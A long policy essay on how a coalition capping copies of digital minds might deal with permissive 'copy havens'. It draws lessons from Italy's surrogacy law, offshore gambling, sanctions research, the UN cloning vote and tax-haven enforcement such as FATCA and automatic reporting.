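Italy has tried to use the nationality ground for a rule about creating people. In October 2024, the Senate approved extending the country's surrogacy ban to Italians who use surrogates abroad. The resulting Law 169 of November 2024 carries penalties of three months to two years in prison and a fine of €600,000 to €1 million (Università Cattolica, *Surrogacy as a universal crime*). The law applies even where surrogacy is legal. Citizens can be prosecuted when they come home (Fortune, *Italy outlaws surrogacy for citizens abroad*, 2024).

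Critics object that Italy's surrogacy law ignores double criminality. Associazione Luca Coscioni, a campaign group that opposed the bill, argues in *Universal Crime of Surrogacy* (2024) that Italy may prosecute a citizen for an ordinary crime abroad only if the other country also treats the act as a crime. The same objection would apply to a copy cap enforced this way, because a firm's directors would face prison for something the haven had licensed.

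No conviction under the new provision appears to have been reported by the middle of 2026. The court decisions that have attracted attention deal with parentage:

- In Pesaro, a juvenile court let a man adopt his partner's child, born through surrogacy abroad, despite the new law. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *The judgment*, the judges wrote that the child needed protection however it had come into the world.
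- JURIST's *Italy dispatch* (2026) reports a ruling in which a court recognised three legal parents for a child born through foreign surrogacy.
- EAPIL's *The Italian Supreme Court on Surrogacy and Filiation Status Abroad* (2026), by an association of specialists in cross-border private law, describes an order that may send a further question to the Supreme Court's joint chambers. The question is whether a judge should weigh the child's interests against public policy before recognising a parent.

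The law may still have deterred some couples from going abroad, though the absence of convictions cannot show how many. Yet surrogacy should be easier to police than copying. Progress Educational Trust's *Italy faces backlash over surrogacy and LGBTQ families* explains that couples used to return with the child and ask the authorities to register the foreign birth certificate, which gave the state a record of the birth and a couple to investigate. A firm that makes copies abroad never has to bring them home or register them. The courts' sympathy for the children also suggests that once 10,000 minds exist, a judge may be reluctant to order anything that ends their lives, even if the firm broke the law by creating them.

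### The American block on offshore gambling

A better-tested method is to cut off the money. Antigua and Barbuda, a small Caribbean country, licensed online casinos for mostly foreign customers, many of them American. When American authorities treated these sites as illegal, the country complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003.

The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body ruled in April 2005 that the United States had promised to open its market to foreign gambling services and that three federal laws broke the promise. It accepted that a country may restrict gambling to protect public morals, but the United States could not rely on that defence because it had not shown that its ban on remote betting applied equally to American companies taking bets on horse races.

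Congress went ahead anyway with the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of October 2006, which forbade gambling businesses to accept payments for illegal online bets and required regulators to make banks and card companies block those payments. PartyGaming, a Gibraltar company with shares on the London stock exchange, earned most of its revenue from Americans. It stopped taking their bets, and its share price fell by more than half in a day.

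Some privately owned rivals stayed. PokerStars, based on the Isle of Man, kept its American customers until April 2011, when federal prosecutors charged its founder and seized its web address. They alleged that poker companies had disguised gamblers' payments as purchases from fake shops selling jewellery, golf balls and other goods. PokerStars then left the American market and agreed in 2012 to a $731 million settlement. The payment block had driven out the most respectable companies within days, but the others left only after nearly five years and a criminal case.

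Antigua got little for its victory. It asked to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year, while the United States said the harm was at most $500,000. In December 2007 the arbitrators allowed $21 million a year, which Antigua could collect by suspending its protection of American copyrights, patents and trademarks. WTO members formally authorised this in January 2013. A large coalition could easily afford to lose a similar case, and it would be more likely to win if its cap treated domestic and foreign hosts alike.

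Blocking payments would work best against a haven that sold directly to the public. An online casino needs payments from thousands of individual gamblers, and a bank could notice any one of them. But the accounting firm's customers pay a company in their own country. The only money that leaves the country is the fee to the host, which may look like any other cloud computing bill.

### The vote on human cloning

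Governments have also tried to agree on a worldwide rule against copying people, in the very different sense of cloning. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a UN treaty against cloning human babies. Almost every government opposed cloning babies, but the United States, Costa Rica and others wanted the treaty to ban cloning embryos for research too. Britain, China and several other countries allowed such research or wanted to keep the option. After more than three years the General Assembly gave up on a treaty and, on 8 March 2005, adopted a declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It called on governments to prohibit all forms of human cloning that were incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life.

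The declaration was not binding, and the countries that voted against it included Britain, China, Japan and South Korea, all of which had scientists who could do research cloning. Britain said it would go on permitting it. A copy cap could fail in the same way if nearly every government agreed to forbid the mass production of voters, but they signed nothing because some insisted on forbidding cheap digital workers too.

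### Pressure on third countries

If the coalition couldn't act against the haven and its hosts directly, it could threaten the people who dealt with them. A primary sanction forbids a country's own citizens and companies to trade with a target, while a secondary sanction punishes foreigners who do so. Suppose a bank in a neutral country earns $1 million a year from the haven's hosts and $1 billion a year from customers in the coalition. If the coalition threatens to bar it from serving those customers, the bank will probably drop the hosts, even though its own country's law lets it serve them.

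The International Law Commission's survey discusses two American laws of 1996 that made this practice notorious. The Helms-Burton Act let Americans sue foreign companies that used property Cuba had confiscated from them. The D'Amato-Kennedy Act threatened foreign companies that invested in the oil industries of Iran and Libya. The European Union, Canada and Mexico responded with blocking statutes, which forbid companies to obey certain foreign rules and stop courts from enforcing judgments based on them. In 1997 Wal-Mart's Canadian branch took Cuban-made pyjamas off its shelves to comply with American law, then put them back because removing them risked breaking Canadian law.

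Blocking statutes have been much less effective when the foreign market matters more. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran and restored its secondary sanctions. The European Union updated its blocking statute to protect companies that kept trading with Iran. But companies feared losing access to the dollar more than a European fine. The French oil company Total gave up its share of a large Iranian gas project, and SWIFT, the Belgian network that carries messages between banks, disconnected Iranian banks.

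The power to enforce a cap abroad belongs mainly to the United States. A coalition that included it could probably scare off many of a small haven's business partners. Without it, the coalition would have far less influence over banks, and if the United States were itself the haven, it could use the same tools against the cap. Governments that support the cap may still resent this way of enforcing it. Bakhin and Davydov (2026), writing from Moscow, argue in *Extraterritorial Jurisdiction of the State* that the existing principles of international law do not protect states from attempts to impose one country's law on everyone. Russia is a major target of such measures, but European governments have made similar complaints.

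### How often sanctions succeed

The record of sanctions is a rough guide to whether a coalition could get a haven to change its own law. Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), in the third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, studied 174 cases since the First World War and judged 34% at least partly successful. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the target did what the sanctioning countries wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed, and counted it as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more. Sanctions succeeded in about half the cases where the goal was a modest change of policy, but in only about 30% where it was to change the regime or another major policy.

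In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, the political scientist Robert Pape (1997) examined the dataset's earlier edition, which counted 40 successes in 115 cases. He accepted a success only if the target conceded a significant part of what was in dispute after sanctions were threatened or used, and nothing else explained the concession better. By his count, force had settled 18 of the 40. In 8 there was no evidence that the target had conceded, 6 were trade disputes, and 3 were unclear. That left 5 successes, or about 4% of the 115 cases.

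Much of the gap comes from how each study defines success. Hufbauer and colleagues count cases where sanctions helped, while Pape counts only those where sanctions worked without force. Pape's definition is more relevant to a coalition that has ruled out war over a copy cap, but it may be too strict for governments that use several kinds of pressure at once. Neither count fully accounts for threats that work before anyone imposes a sanction.

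Newer data do not suggest sanctions are becoming more effective. In *The Global Sanctions Data Base*, Felbermayr, Kirilakha and colleagues (2020) found that the success rate across 729 cases from 1950 to 2016 rose until 1995 and then fell. They judged success largely from official statements, which may overstate how well the sanctions worked for the governments that imposed them.

A haven might give in more easily than the average country in these datasets, because its motive is money. Suppose the small country in the earlier example, which earns $876 million a year in fees from hosts, has other output of $5 billion a year. *The Impact of UN and US Economic Sanctions on GDP Growth* (Neuenkirch and Neumeier, 2015) estimates that UN sanctions reduce a target's annual growth per person by 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points, and that the effect lasts about ten years. If the haven's other output fell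 a further 3% behind its previous path each year, the annual loss would first exceed the fees in the seventh year. Cutting the hosts off from their customers would work faster, because the fees would disappear too. A government that allowed copying out of conviction, or because it feared a rival, might hold out much longer. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme.

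### What sanctions cost the people and minds inside

*Effects of International Sanctions on Age-Specific Mortality* (Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot, 2025) compares death rates in 152 countries between 1971 and 2021. It estimates that sanctions imposed by individual governments or blocs without UN authority are associated with about 564,000 deaths a year, roughly the toll of armed conflict. It finds no clear effect for UN sanctions. Governments usually sanction countries that are already in trouble, which could itself raise death rates. The study tries to adjust for this, but such comparisons can't do so completely.

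Estimates of this kind have been badly wrong before. In the 1990s many people believed that UN sanctions had killed half a million Iraqi children. In *Changing Views on Child Mortality and Economic Sanctions in Iraq*, Dyson and Cetorelli (2017) argue that Saddam Hussein's government had manipulated the survey behind that figure, and that later surveys found no great rise in child deaths. Nobody disputes that sanctions made ordinary Iraqis much poorer.

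The digital minds in a haven would have even less protection. If their pay had already fallen to the cost of running them, they would have no savings. Sanctions that reduced the price of their work or raised the price of electricity or spare parts would then leave them unable to cover their costs, and their hosts would have a reason to switch them off. Bombing the data centre would destroy every instance in it, along with any mind file that had no backup elsewhere.

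The coalition could reduce this harm by giving hosts time to save each instance as a file that could be restarted later. It could also offer to take the minds in, but admitting 10,000 of them would break its own cap unless it made an exception. If it did, a firm could create extra copies abroad and wait for the coalition to admit them. If it refused, a coalition whose cap was meant to prevent bad lives would be enforcing it by leaving thousands of minds stored as files, with no date set for restarting them.

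## The view that permissive countries should stay open

A mind facing indefinite storage would have good reason to want some country to stay outside the coalition, and so would anyone who thinks the cap is a mistake. Most arguments for havens are older ones about emigration, local government and free trade zones, so applying them to digital minds is an inference.

### Learning from countries with different rules

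A cap of 100 instances per firm might be ten times too low, or unnecessary. Legislators would have to guess whether copies are conscious, how they would vote and how far they would push down wages. If every country adopted the same cap, nobody could see what happens without one. Bostrom and Shulman wrote in 2023 that it would be premature to call for government regulation given how little anyone knew, and they warned against making many specific, permanent choices early.

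Kichanova (2025), in *Beyond Freeports*, argues generally for governing by experiment. She works for the Free Cities Foundation, which promotes self-governing cities, and wrote the paper for a British free-market think tank. She wants Britain to create several cities modelled on Hong Kong, each with its own planning rules and form of government, so that the rest of the country can adopt whatever works. According to the foreword, failures are useful too, because they clear the way for something better.

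People can move away from a failed city, but the copies made in a failed copying experiment would still exist. A haven that reversed its policy after ten years could return to a small population only by deleting or storing most of its minds. The warning about permanent choices therefore applies to havens as well as caps.

A haven also spoils the comparison it is supposed to provide. In the accounting example, human accountants in the capped country compete with 10,100 instances, 10,000 of which work from abroad. An economist comparing accountants' pay in the two countries might find no difference and conclude that caps do nothing for wages, when in fact the haven had undone the cap.

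The coalition could run a cleaner trial than a haven would provide by giving one region a higher limit for five years, letting inspectors in and keeping the copies' work off the market elsewhere. But it might never approve a trial if it expected to dislike the result. That risk is a better reason to want a country outside its control than the quality of the evidence a haven would produce.

### Exit as a check on governments

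Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, asked how a government could learn how much people want to spend on shared goods such as police and beaches. People who expect to pay according to their answer have a reason to understate what they want, so Tiebout proposed watching where they move. A family that cares about schools picks a suburb that spends money on them, and a town that offers poor value loses residents. By the same reasoning, a country with a pointlessly strict cap would lose hosts and tax revenue until it loosened the cap.

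The Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against tax havens, regards this paper as arguably the main intellectual foundation of the case for tax competition. Tiebout's own claim was narrower. He was writing about towns and suburbs, and he assumed that people could move freely, knew what each town offered and lived on dividends, so they did not need a job nearby. He also assumed at first that no town's policies affected its neighbours. But he noted that inadequate law enforcement in one town harms the next, and that when such effects are large enough the towns may need some form of joint government. Cheap copies that work for customers across the border are an effect of this kind.

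Digital minds could travel more easily than humans. Hanson expected uploads to cross long distances over ordinary communication lines, and Bostrom and Shulman think that a move from one computer to another can count as survival. But somebody has to send the mind's file and a new host has to start it. Either can refuse, and a mind without savings could not pay them to agree.

Hirschman (1978), in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, distinguishes exit (leaving) from voice (staying and complaining), and describes eighteenth-century writers' hopes that exit would improve government. Montesquieu thought that merchants who could send their wealth abroad as bills of exchange (written orders to pay) had forced rulers to govern more wisely. Turgot, a French statesman, wrote in 1778 that the chance of asylum in America would oblige European governments to be just. The founders of HavenCo, which rented out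 servers on a sea platform from 2000, had similar hopes for moving data offshore.

Hirschman worried more about exit in his own time. Rich people often moved their money abroad when a government planned to tax their privileges or share the gains from growth more equally, which made reform harder. For a host, a copy cap is a similar kind of reform. The accounting firm can send its mind file abroad within an hour, but its instances go only where the firm sends them. The threat of exit therefore makes governments more responsive to what firms want, but not to what the minds want.

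Exit can weaken voice, too. Hirschman cites a study of Italy in the decade before the First World War, which found that higher emigration was associated with fewer socialist votes. If the instances most willing to protest all escaped to a haven, the others might have nobody to speak for them. But Hirschman also suggests that emigration may have helped extend the vote in Europe, because governments felt safer doing so once many of their angriest citizens had left.

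In the late 1950s Ireland was losing about 1.5% of its residents a year to emigration, and in 1958 it adopted a plan to keep them by developing its economy. East Germany instead built the Berlin Wall to stop people from leaving. A coalition that was losing digital minds could likewise treat them better or ban sending mind files abroad. The ban would trap law-abiding minds without stopping a firm that smuggled files.

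Kichanova argues that employers in American mining towns had to pay competitive wages because miners could leave for jobs elsewhere, and that renting company houses made leaving easier. An instance cannot threaten to leave if its host controls its only connection to the outside world, no matter how many countries would admit it.

Kichanova's most promising modern example is Próspera, a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán. She once worked for the architects who designed its homes. Firms there can choose to operate under Honduran rules, those of any country in the OECD (a group of mostly rich democracies), or their own code if the zone's council approves. Once Próspera has 1,000 residents, they can propose changes to its charter by referendum. If a haven adopted that rule and counted each instance of a digital mind as a resident, a host could reach the threshold in an afternoon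 by copying one loyal mind.

A refuge can also close. In 2022 Honduras's Congress repealed the law that allowed such zones, and in 2024 the Supreme Court ruled them unconstitutional.

### Taxing copies instead of banning them

Hanson argues that copying lowers wages but raises total wealth, so the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Suppose people in one coalition country buy 1 million hours of accounting a year from human accountants at $30 an hour, and a haven offers the same work for $2 an hour. The customers save $28 million. The accountants lose $30 million in fees but earn $10 million in other work, so they are $20 million worse off. The country as a whole gains $8 million.

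Its government could charge a $20 levy on each imported hour and give the money to the accountants, who would then be as well off as before. Customers would pay $22 an hour instead of $30. A ban would also protect the accountants, but the country would give up the $8 million.

In this example, no one has to pay the compensation. The haven collects fees from its hosts and has no reason to share them with accountants abroad. The accountants' own government would have to find out which work came from copies and then choose to spend money on helping the accountants. Hanson admits that politicians have often failed to make deals like this.

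Hanson thought people could also protect themselves by owning shares in the firms that lend money to uploads. If most people did so, they could stop working and still get richer. Those without savings could trade part of their future wages for shares, but only before wages fell. He expected some people would not bother and would later ask the government to rescue them.

The tax also looks less fair if the copies count as people. Hanson points out in a footnote that it would take money from the poor and give it to the relatively rich. The copies paying it would earn barely enough to keep running, and the money would go to humans who owned houses.

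Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a very rich future could satisfy almost everybody. They imagine giving 99.99% of resources to digital minds, which would benefit far more from them than humans would, and 0.01% to humans. Because digital minds would create enormous wealth, an ordinary human might find this at least 90% as desirable as humans getting everything. But somebody has to enforce the human share, and a country that attracts hosts by promising to leave them alone is unlikely to do it.

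Even generous payments would serve only some of the purposes of a cap. Money can replace lost wages, but it can't undo an attack by a rogue AI system or an election decided by mass-produced voters.

Hanson also argued for openness everywhere rather than in a few havens. He thought violence was more common between groups that lived apart, so he advised against banishing uploads to space or the sea and wanted them to live, work and trade among ordinary people. An island crowded with ten million copies that no other country would admit is close to what he warned against.

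### Refuge and engineered consent

If an instance is a person, a country that saves it from deletion saves a life. A mind that only wants permission to copy itself has a weaker claim, because it can go on living without the copy. Bostrom and Shulman think freedom of reproduction would need adapting for AIs, much as campaign finance laws limit billionaires' use of money to influence elections.

Storing instances instead of deleting them would reduce the need for refuge. Bostrom and Shulman already recommend storage for the most advanced current AIs, and suggest that spending about 0.1% of an AI's running budget on it might be reasonable. For an instance that costs $1 an hour to run, this would be a tenth of a cent an hour.

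Havens may be dangerous for the minds that move there. Bostrom and Shulman warn that minds could be "imprisoned, severely mistreated, involuntarily copied" inside a computer without anyone outside noticing, and they want something like child protective services for them. Hanson adds that torturing an upload would leave no direct physical evidence. A government could allow unlimited copying and still inspect its hosts for cruelty, but many hosts would choose a haven because it had little oversight.

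The haven might require hosts to get each mind's consent, but that rule would not stop a host from copying a compliant worker in bulk. Suppose a host offers 1,000 different minds a hard life for no more than their running costs, and 999 refuse. The host then makes a million copies of the one that agrees. Every worker will sincerely tell an inspector that it consents.

Hanson expected investors to look for candidates like this, favoring capable people with the most extreme and pliable values because they would be the most likely to repay their loans. Bostrom and Shulman don't think it is generally wrong to design an AI with particular motives, but they think we should try not to create a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of its own creation.

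One safeguard is to let an earlier saved version of a mind veto later changes to it. That would stop a host from rewriting an unwilling worker, but not from choosing a willing one and copying it many times. An inspector would therefore have to judge both whether the workers had agreed to their lives and whether those lives were good.

### An instance that flees

Ines is an imaginary emulation of an accountant. Her firm has permission to run 100 instances but runs 101 by mistake, and an inspector orders the firm to delete her. A sympathetic engineer sends her file to a host in a haven, who starts it and charges her $2 an hour in rent for a machine that costs him $1. The instance at the firm then shuts down. Ines is safe, and she keeps what she earns beyond her rent.

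A week later, the host starts 1,000 copies of Ines from her file without asking her, and keeps their earnings. Ines herself brings him a profit of $1 an hour. On the earlier figures, each copy brings him $29 an hour, or $29,000 an hour for all of them. The haven sets no limit on copies, and its law may treat the file as his property.

Each copy remembers the deletion order and the escape, and has as much reason as Ines to fear deletion. A court can't remedy this by deleting the copies, because that would do to 1,000 people what Ines fled to avoid. It could order the host to hand over the copies' earnings and let the copies move elsewhere. But they would all still be competing for the same accounting jobs, so Ines's own pay would probably fall.

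Asking Ines's permission in advance might not have helped. If the host had made copying a condition of taking her in, she would probably have agreed to avoid deletion, and all 1,000 copies would then remember agreeing.

The haven could protect Ines only by stopping her host before he made the copies. To do that, it would need a record of which instances he was allowed to run and inspectors who could count the ones on his machines. The coalition needs the same tools to enforce a cap. A country that refuses to count instances can protect Ines from the coalition, but it can't stop her host from making the copies.

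### What the minds might want

Digital minds might disagree about havens. Some might be content to serve their owners as property and have little use for a refuge. Others might want to keep their earnings, refuse work and choose where to live, rights they could have trouble getting at home. The experts whom Caviola and Saad surveyed expected that, ten years after the first digital minds, about half of citizens would support protecting them from harm and about a third would support wider civil rights.

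Minds that want independence might still oppose unlimited copying, because it would push their pay down to their running costs and let a host replace strikers with copies of a more compliant mind. Hanson thought that some families of copies might limit their own numbers to keep their wages up. Families that did so could not bind the others, so they might welcome a legal cap that applied to all.

Polling a haven's residents would not easily settle the matter. Suppose a haven begins with 100 minds, only one of which favours unlimited copying. If that one makes 9,900 copies of itself and the others make none, a poll will find that 9,901 of the 10,000 residents, or 99%, favour unlimited copying, although nobody has changed their mind.

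Hanson would count the copies' approval as real. He compares uploads who would rather have many poorer copies than one richer one to parents who accept the expense of children. That is a fair reply if the copies' lives are good, but the other 99 minds never chose to compete with them.

### Freedom to leave and freedom to copy

Freedom to leave and freedom to copy are separate policies, and a country could allow either without the other. The table applies the four combinations to Ines.

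| | Copying limited | Copying unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| Minds may leave | Ines can move to a new host, who may run only her | Ines can move, but her new host can copy her, and the copies can then leave him |
| Minds may not leave | The firm must delete or store Ines | A host can copy Ines, and neither she nor the copies can get away |

The argument from refuge supports only the freedom to leave. Moving does not increase the number of running instances, because the instance in the old country stops as the one in the new country starts. Coalition countries could therefore offer refuge to each other's minds without giving up their caps. A country with a limit of 1 million instances might keep 10,000 places free for minds that move there. To stop firms from exploiting the offer, the coalition would have to charge them for the upkeep of every instance they made illegally.

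This would not help a mind that every member of the coalition wanted to delete. Such a mind would need a country outside the coalition, or at least one that made its own decisions about fugitives. That country could enforce a strict cap and still refuse to send anyone back to be deleted, just as many countries with strict murder laws refuse to extradite people who would face execution, so it would not have to be a copy haven.

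## Tax havens: how much moved and what brought it back

Tax havens are the best-documented case of an activity moving to where the rules are laxer. Rich people have hidden money abroad since the 1920s while still living in their home countries, and since 2009 governments have tried several ways to stop them. Economists have roughly measured the effect of each attempt.

### How much moved

Offshore wealth is the shares, bonds and bank deposits that people keep in financial centres outside the country where they live. Faye, Godar and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Global Offshore Wealth, 2001-2023* that it came to about $13 trillion in 2023, or about 10% of world output and 7% of all household financial wealth.

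Faye and colleagues estimate offshore wealth from a gap in the world's accounts. If a French woman owns American shares through a Swiss bank, American statisticians record that a foreigner owns them. Swiss statisticians leave them out because they don't belong to a Swiss resident, and French statisticians miss them because they survey French institutions. As a result, when economists add up every country's records, the world seems to owe more than it owns. Faye and colleagues adjust this gap for governments that don't publish all their holdings, such as China's, and then add an estimate for bank deposits.

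Offshore wealth grew from about 2% of world output in 1980 to about 10% in the early 2000s, while governments lifted capital controls, and it has stayed near 10% since. Around 2007, owners failed to declare 90% to 95% of it. Hiding money abroad was easy then and rarely punished, yet households kept about 93% of their financial wealth at home. Most had too little money to make a Swiss account worthwhile. In Scandinavia, the richest 0.01% of households owned about half of offshore wealth, according to *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* (Alstadsæter, Godar and colleagues, 2023), written for the EU Tax Observatory, a research centre in Paris.

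Companies moved a much larger share. A multinational can transfer its trademark to a subsidiary in a haven and have its other subsidiaries pay to use it. The profit then appears in the haven, although nobody has moved a factory or a shop. Alstadsæter and colleagues estimate that multinationals shifted $1 trillion into havens in 2022, or 35% of the profits they booked outside their home countries. Governments lost nearly 10% of their corporate tax revenue as a result.

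The economists Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman produced the series behind these figures. They compare how much profit foreign-owned and local companies in a haven report for each dollar of wages. If local companies report 40 cents and foreign-owned ones report $4, they count the extra $3.60 as shifted. This could overstate the shifting if foreign-owned companies are more profitable for some other reason.

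Most firms that wanted to run thousands of copies would have lawyers and accountants, so they would probably behave more like multinationals than like ordinary savers. But neither 7% nor 35% is a forecast for copies, because tax havens mostly attract entries in account books, which are cheaper to move than computing.

### The treaties of 2009

In April 2009, during the financial crisis, the G20 governments threatened havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties to exchange bank information. Within five days every haven had agreed. The G20 announced that the era of bank secrecy was over, and havens signed more than 300 treaties by the end of the year.

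The treaties let a government ask about a particular taxpayer it had reason to suspect, but it couldn't ask for a list of everyone with an account. From 2006 to 2010 the United States made only 894 requests under more than 80 treaties, although one Swiss bank admitted in 2008 to having over 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy*, tested how the treaties affected deposits in tax havens. They used confidential quarterly data from the Bank for International Settlements on how much the residents of each country had on deposit in each of 13 havens, from the end of 2003 to the middle of 2011. They could compare the change in French deposits in Switzerland after those two countries signed a treaty, for example, with the change for pairs of countries that had none. As a check, they ran the same test on deposits that banks hold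 with one another, which have nothing to do with personal tax evasion, and found no effect.

A treaty reduced deposits by about 11%. Some of the deposits belonged to companies that had no reason to worry about the treaties, so the evaders must have reacted more strongly. If evaders owned half the deposits, as Johannesen and Zucman think likely, they withdrew about 22% of their money.

Very little of the money in tax havens returned to its owners' home countries. Deposits in havens stayed at about $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011. When a country signed another treaty with a haven, its residents' deposits rose by about 1.2% in each haven that had no treaty with it, but did not rise in havens that had one. Deposits grew by 60% in Cyprus, which signed two treaties that met the international standard, and fell by 15% in Guernsey, which signed 19.

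For example, after France and Switzerland reached their agreement, one of France's richest people was recorded discussing with her wealth manager what to do with $160 million in two undeclared Swiss accounts. He suggested moving it to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, which had no such agreement with France. The money returned to France only after the recordings became public.

Economists use the term "leakage" for the share of an activity that reappears elsewhere after a government suppresses it. In this case leakage was close to 100%, at least for the deposits that moved. A coalition that signed agreements with copy havens one at a time might get the same result, since a firm could send its mind file to any haven that had not yet signed.

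The target of 12 treaties also encouraged havens to sign agreements that did them no harm. Almost a third of the treaties that havens signed in 2009 were with other havens, and these helped nobody collect tax. With 52 havens and about 220 countries, a complete network would have needed around 11,000 treaties. Johannesen and Zucman concluded that a single agreement covering every country would work better.

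### UBS and the 30% threat

UBS, the Swiss bank with 19,000 undeclared American clients, agreed in February 2009 to pay $780 million to settle a criminal charge that it had helped Americans evade tax. Later that year the Swiss government agreed to hand over details of about 4,450 accounts, despite the country's secrecy laws. UBS had a large business in the United States and could hardly risk a conviction there.

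Congress then put similar pressure on every foreign bank with the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act of 2010 (FATCA), which requires them to identify their American customers and report the accounts to the American tax authority. If a bank refuses, anyone who pays it interest, dividends or certain other income from the United States has to hold back 30% and send it to the American government.

Suppose a bank holds $10 billion of American securities for customers around the world. At a 3% yield, the securities bring in $300 million a year, and refusing to report would cost the bank and its customers $90 million of that. If the bank also looks after $500 million of hidden American money for a 1% annual fee, it earns $5 million a year from the secret accounts, so keeping them secret would be foolish. Many governments signed agreements with the United States so that their banks could report legally.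 By 2022 these agreements covered 113 countries, according to *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency*, a review for the EU Tax Observatory (Parrinello, 2026).

A coalition could copy this method by asking foreign hosts to report how many instances they ran for owners in the coalition, and withholding 30% of payments to any host that refused. A cloud computing company might have $100 million a year in sales to the coalition, including $5 million from unreported digital minds. It would lose $30 million a year by refusing, so it would either report the minds or stop hosting them.

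A host that only runs copies has less to lose. On the earlier figures, withholding 30% of what an instance earns takes $9 an hour and still leaves $20 of profit. The threat would probably drive copies out of large cloud companies and into small specialist ones, where the rate would have to be much higher than 30% to be a deterrent.

### What automatic reporting changed

The Common Reporting Standard, which the OECD announced in 2014, extended the idea behind FATCA to other countries. Banks identify customers who are tax residents of other countries. Every year they send each of these customers' balances and investment income to the local tax authority, which passes the information to the customer's home country. No one has to suspect the customer first. The exchanges began in 2017 and more than 100 countries now take part.

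*Cross border tax evasion after the common reporting standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2020) compared deposits in havens with deposits in other financial centres between 2014 and 2017. It found that the new standard reduced foreigners' deposits in havens by 11.5%, and that the United States, which did not join the standard, had become an attractive place for such deposits. Under FATCA, the United States sends other countries much less information than it receives from them, and American banks don't have to report the people behind accounts that belong to companies.

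Faye and colleagues estimate that the American share of the world's offshore wealth rose from 2% in 2001 to 10% in 2023. Part of that rise may have other causes, such as the strength of American financial markets. *A Call to Action* (Spengel, Casi and colleagues, 2019) urged other governments to press the United States to join, and argued that evasion would end only when no attractive location was left.

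Deposits are a poor measure of evasion, because an owner can leave the money in Switzerland and start declaring it. Most owners seem to have done this. Offshore wealth hardly changed as a share of world output after automatic reporting began, but tax authorities could now see most of it. Researchers working with Danish tax records estimated that reporting had closed about 70% of Denmark's offshore tax gap. Alstadsæter and colleagues extended the Danish result to the whole world, and in their central scenario owners were evading tax on 27% of offshore wealth in 2022. They conclude that offshore evasion fell by about two-thirds in less than ten years.

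Denmark may not be typical. Parrinello warns that other tax authorities may receive worse information or be less able to use it, and reports that the wealth havens declare under the standard is about 40% lower than independent estimates of what they hold. The Tax Justice Network, in its *State of Tax Justice 2025 Methodology Offshore Tax Evasion* (2025), still puts undeclared wealth at about $13.6 trillion. It starts from a similar gap in the world's accounts but treats the gap as hidden wealth, whereas Alstadsæter and colleagues think owners now declare most of it. Their lower estimate of hidden wealth seems more believable because the Danish records are direct evidence that some of the gap is no longer hidden, but nobody can be confident how far hidden wealth has fallen outside the countries that have studied it.

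The methods that people use to avoid reporting would also be useful to someone hiding copies:

- Companies own only 3% of the reported accounts in a sample of 16 countries, but those accounts hold 48% of the money. Tax authorities can match 82% to 96% of individuals' accounts to a taxpayer. In Denmark and Britain they could find the owners of only 60% of the companies that exist just to hold investments.
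- A leak from a bank on the Isle of Man showed that 81% of the wealth belonging to customers from participating countries was not the bank's to report. The rules let it leave the job to investment firms and trust companies, some of which the customers themselves controlled.
- Owners moved into assets that the standard left out. About 9% of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016 went into British property.
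- Some countries sell citizenship for as little as $100,000. A buyer can show a bank the new passport and have the account reported to the wrong government.

Parrinello cites a study which found that when havens strongly enforced the rules, the return of money increased by up to 73%, while weak enforcement had no effect.

Poorer countries have gained less. To receive information, a government has to be able to collect and protect the same information about foreigners, which many cannot afford to do. Godar and Vergara (2026), in *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency*, find that automatic exchange covers close to 100% of the offshore wealth of North Americans and Europeans but misses 37% of the wealth from sub-Saharan Africa and 48% from the Middle East and North Africa. Exchange formally covers 76% of Latin Americans' offshore wealth, but they keep 44% of that wealth in the United States,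 and if those holdings remain mostly secret, coverage drops to 44%. A copy cap that relied on host reports could have the same weakness, and would then do least for workers in countries that couldn't afford to join.

### Taxing what a haven leaves untaxed

Reporting helps governments tax people, but a company can shift profits even when tax authorities can see it. In 2021 more than 140 countries and territories agreed on a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of large multinationals, which reduces what a haven can gain from a low rate.

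Suppose a French company earns $100 million in a haven that taxes profits at 5%. It pays the haven $5 million and still owes $10 million to reach the 15% minimum. According to the accounting firm RSM, the haven can collect this $10 million first, by adding a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, France may collect the money, and if France doesn't either, other countries where the company operates may do so. The company pays $15 million in every case, so the haven's low rate no longer attracts it, and a haven that doesn't collect the $10 million leaves it to another government.

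There are large exceptions. In the first year, a company could exclude from the calculation profits equal to 8% of its buildings and equipment and 10% of its payroll. If the French company had $200 million of equipment and a $50 million payroll in the haven, $21 million of its profit would escape the top-up. This exclusion was meant to spare real businesses, but Alstadsæter and colleagues point out that it rewards companies for moving production to low-tax countries. A data centre full of chips would qualify for the exclusion. The same researchers estimated in 2023 that a 15% minimum without exceptions would raise about 9% of the world's corporate tax revenue, and that the exceptions had cut this to less than 5%.

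One of those exceptions was temporary relief for American companies, which has since become broader. In June 2025 the G7 governments agreed that groups with an American parent should be exempt from the rules that let other countries collect the top-up. On 5 January 2026 the OECD announced that 147 countries and territories had accepted this "side-by-side" arrangement. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the justification is that American law already taxes these groups' domestic and foreign profits heavily enough.

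The exemption applies to financial years starting in 2026 or later. When the package came out, only the United States qualified, according to a summary by RSM. A haven's own domestic top-up tax still applies to American groups, according to EY (2026), another accounting firm. But if the haven has no such tax, European and Asian governments cannot tax the group's profits there under the minimum tax, and only the United States can tax what the haven leaves untaxed. A haven therefore loses less by taxing an American group lightly than by doing the same for a French one. American multinationals account for about 40% of the profits that companies shift.

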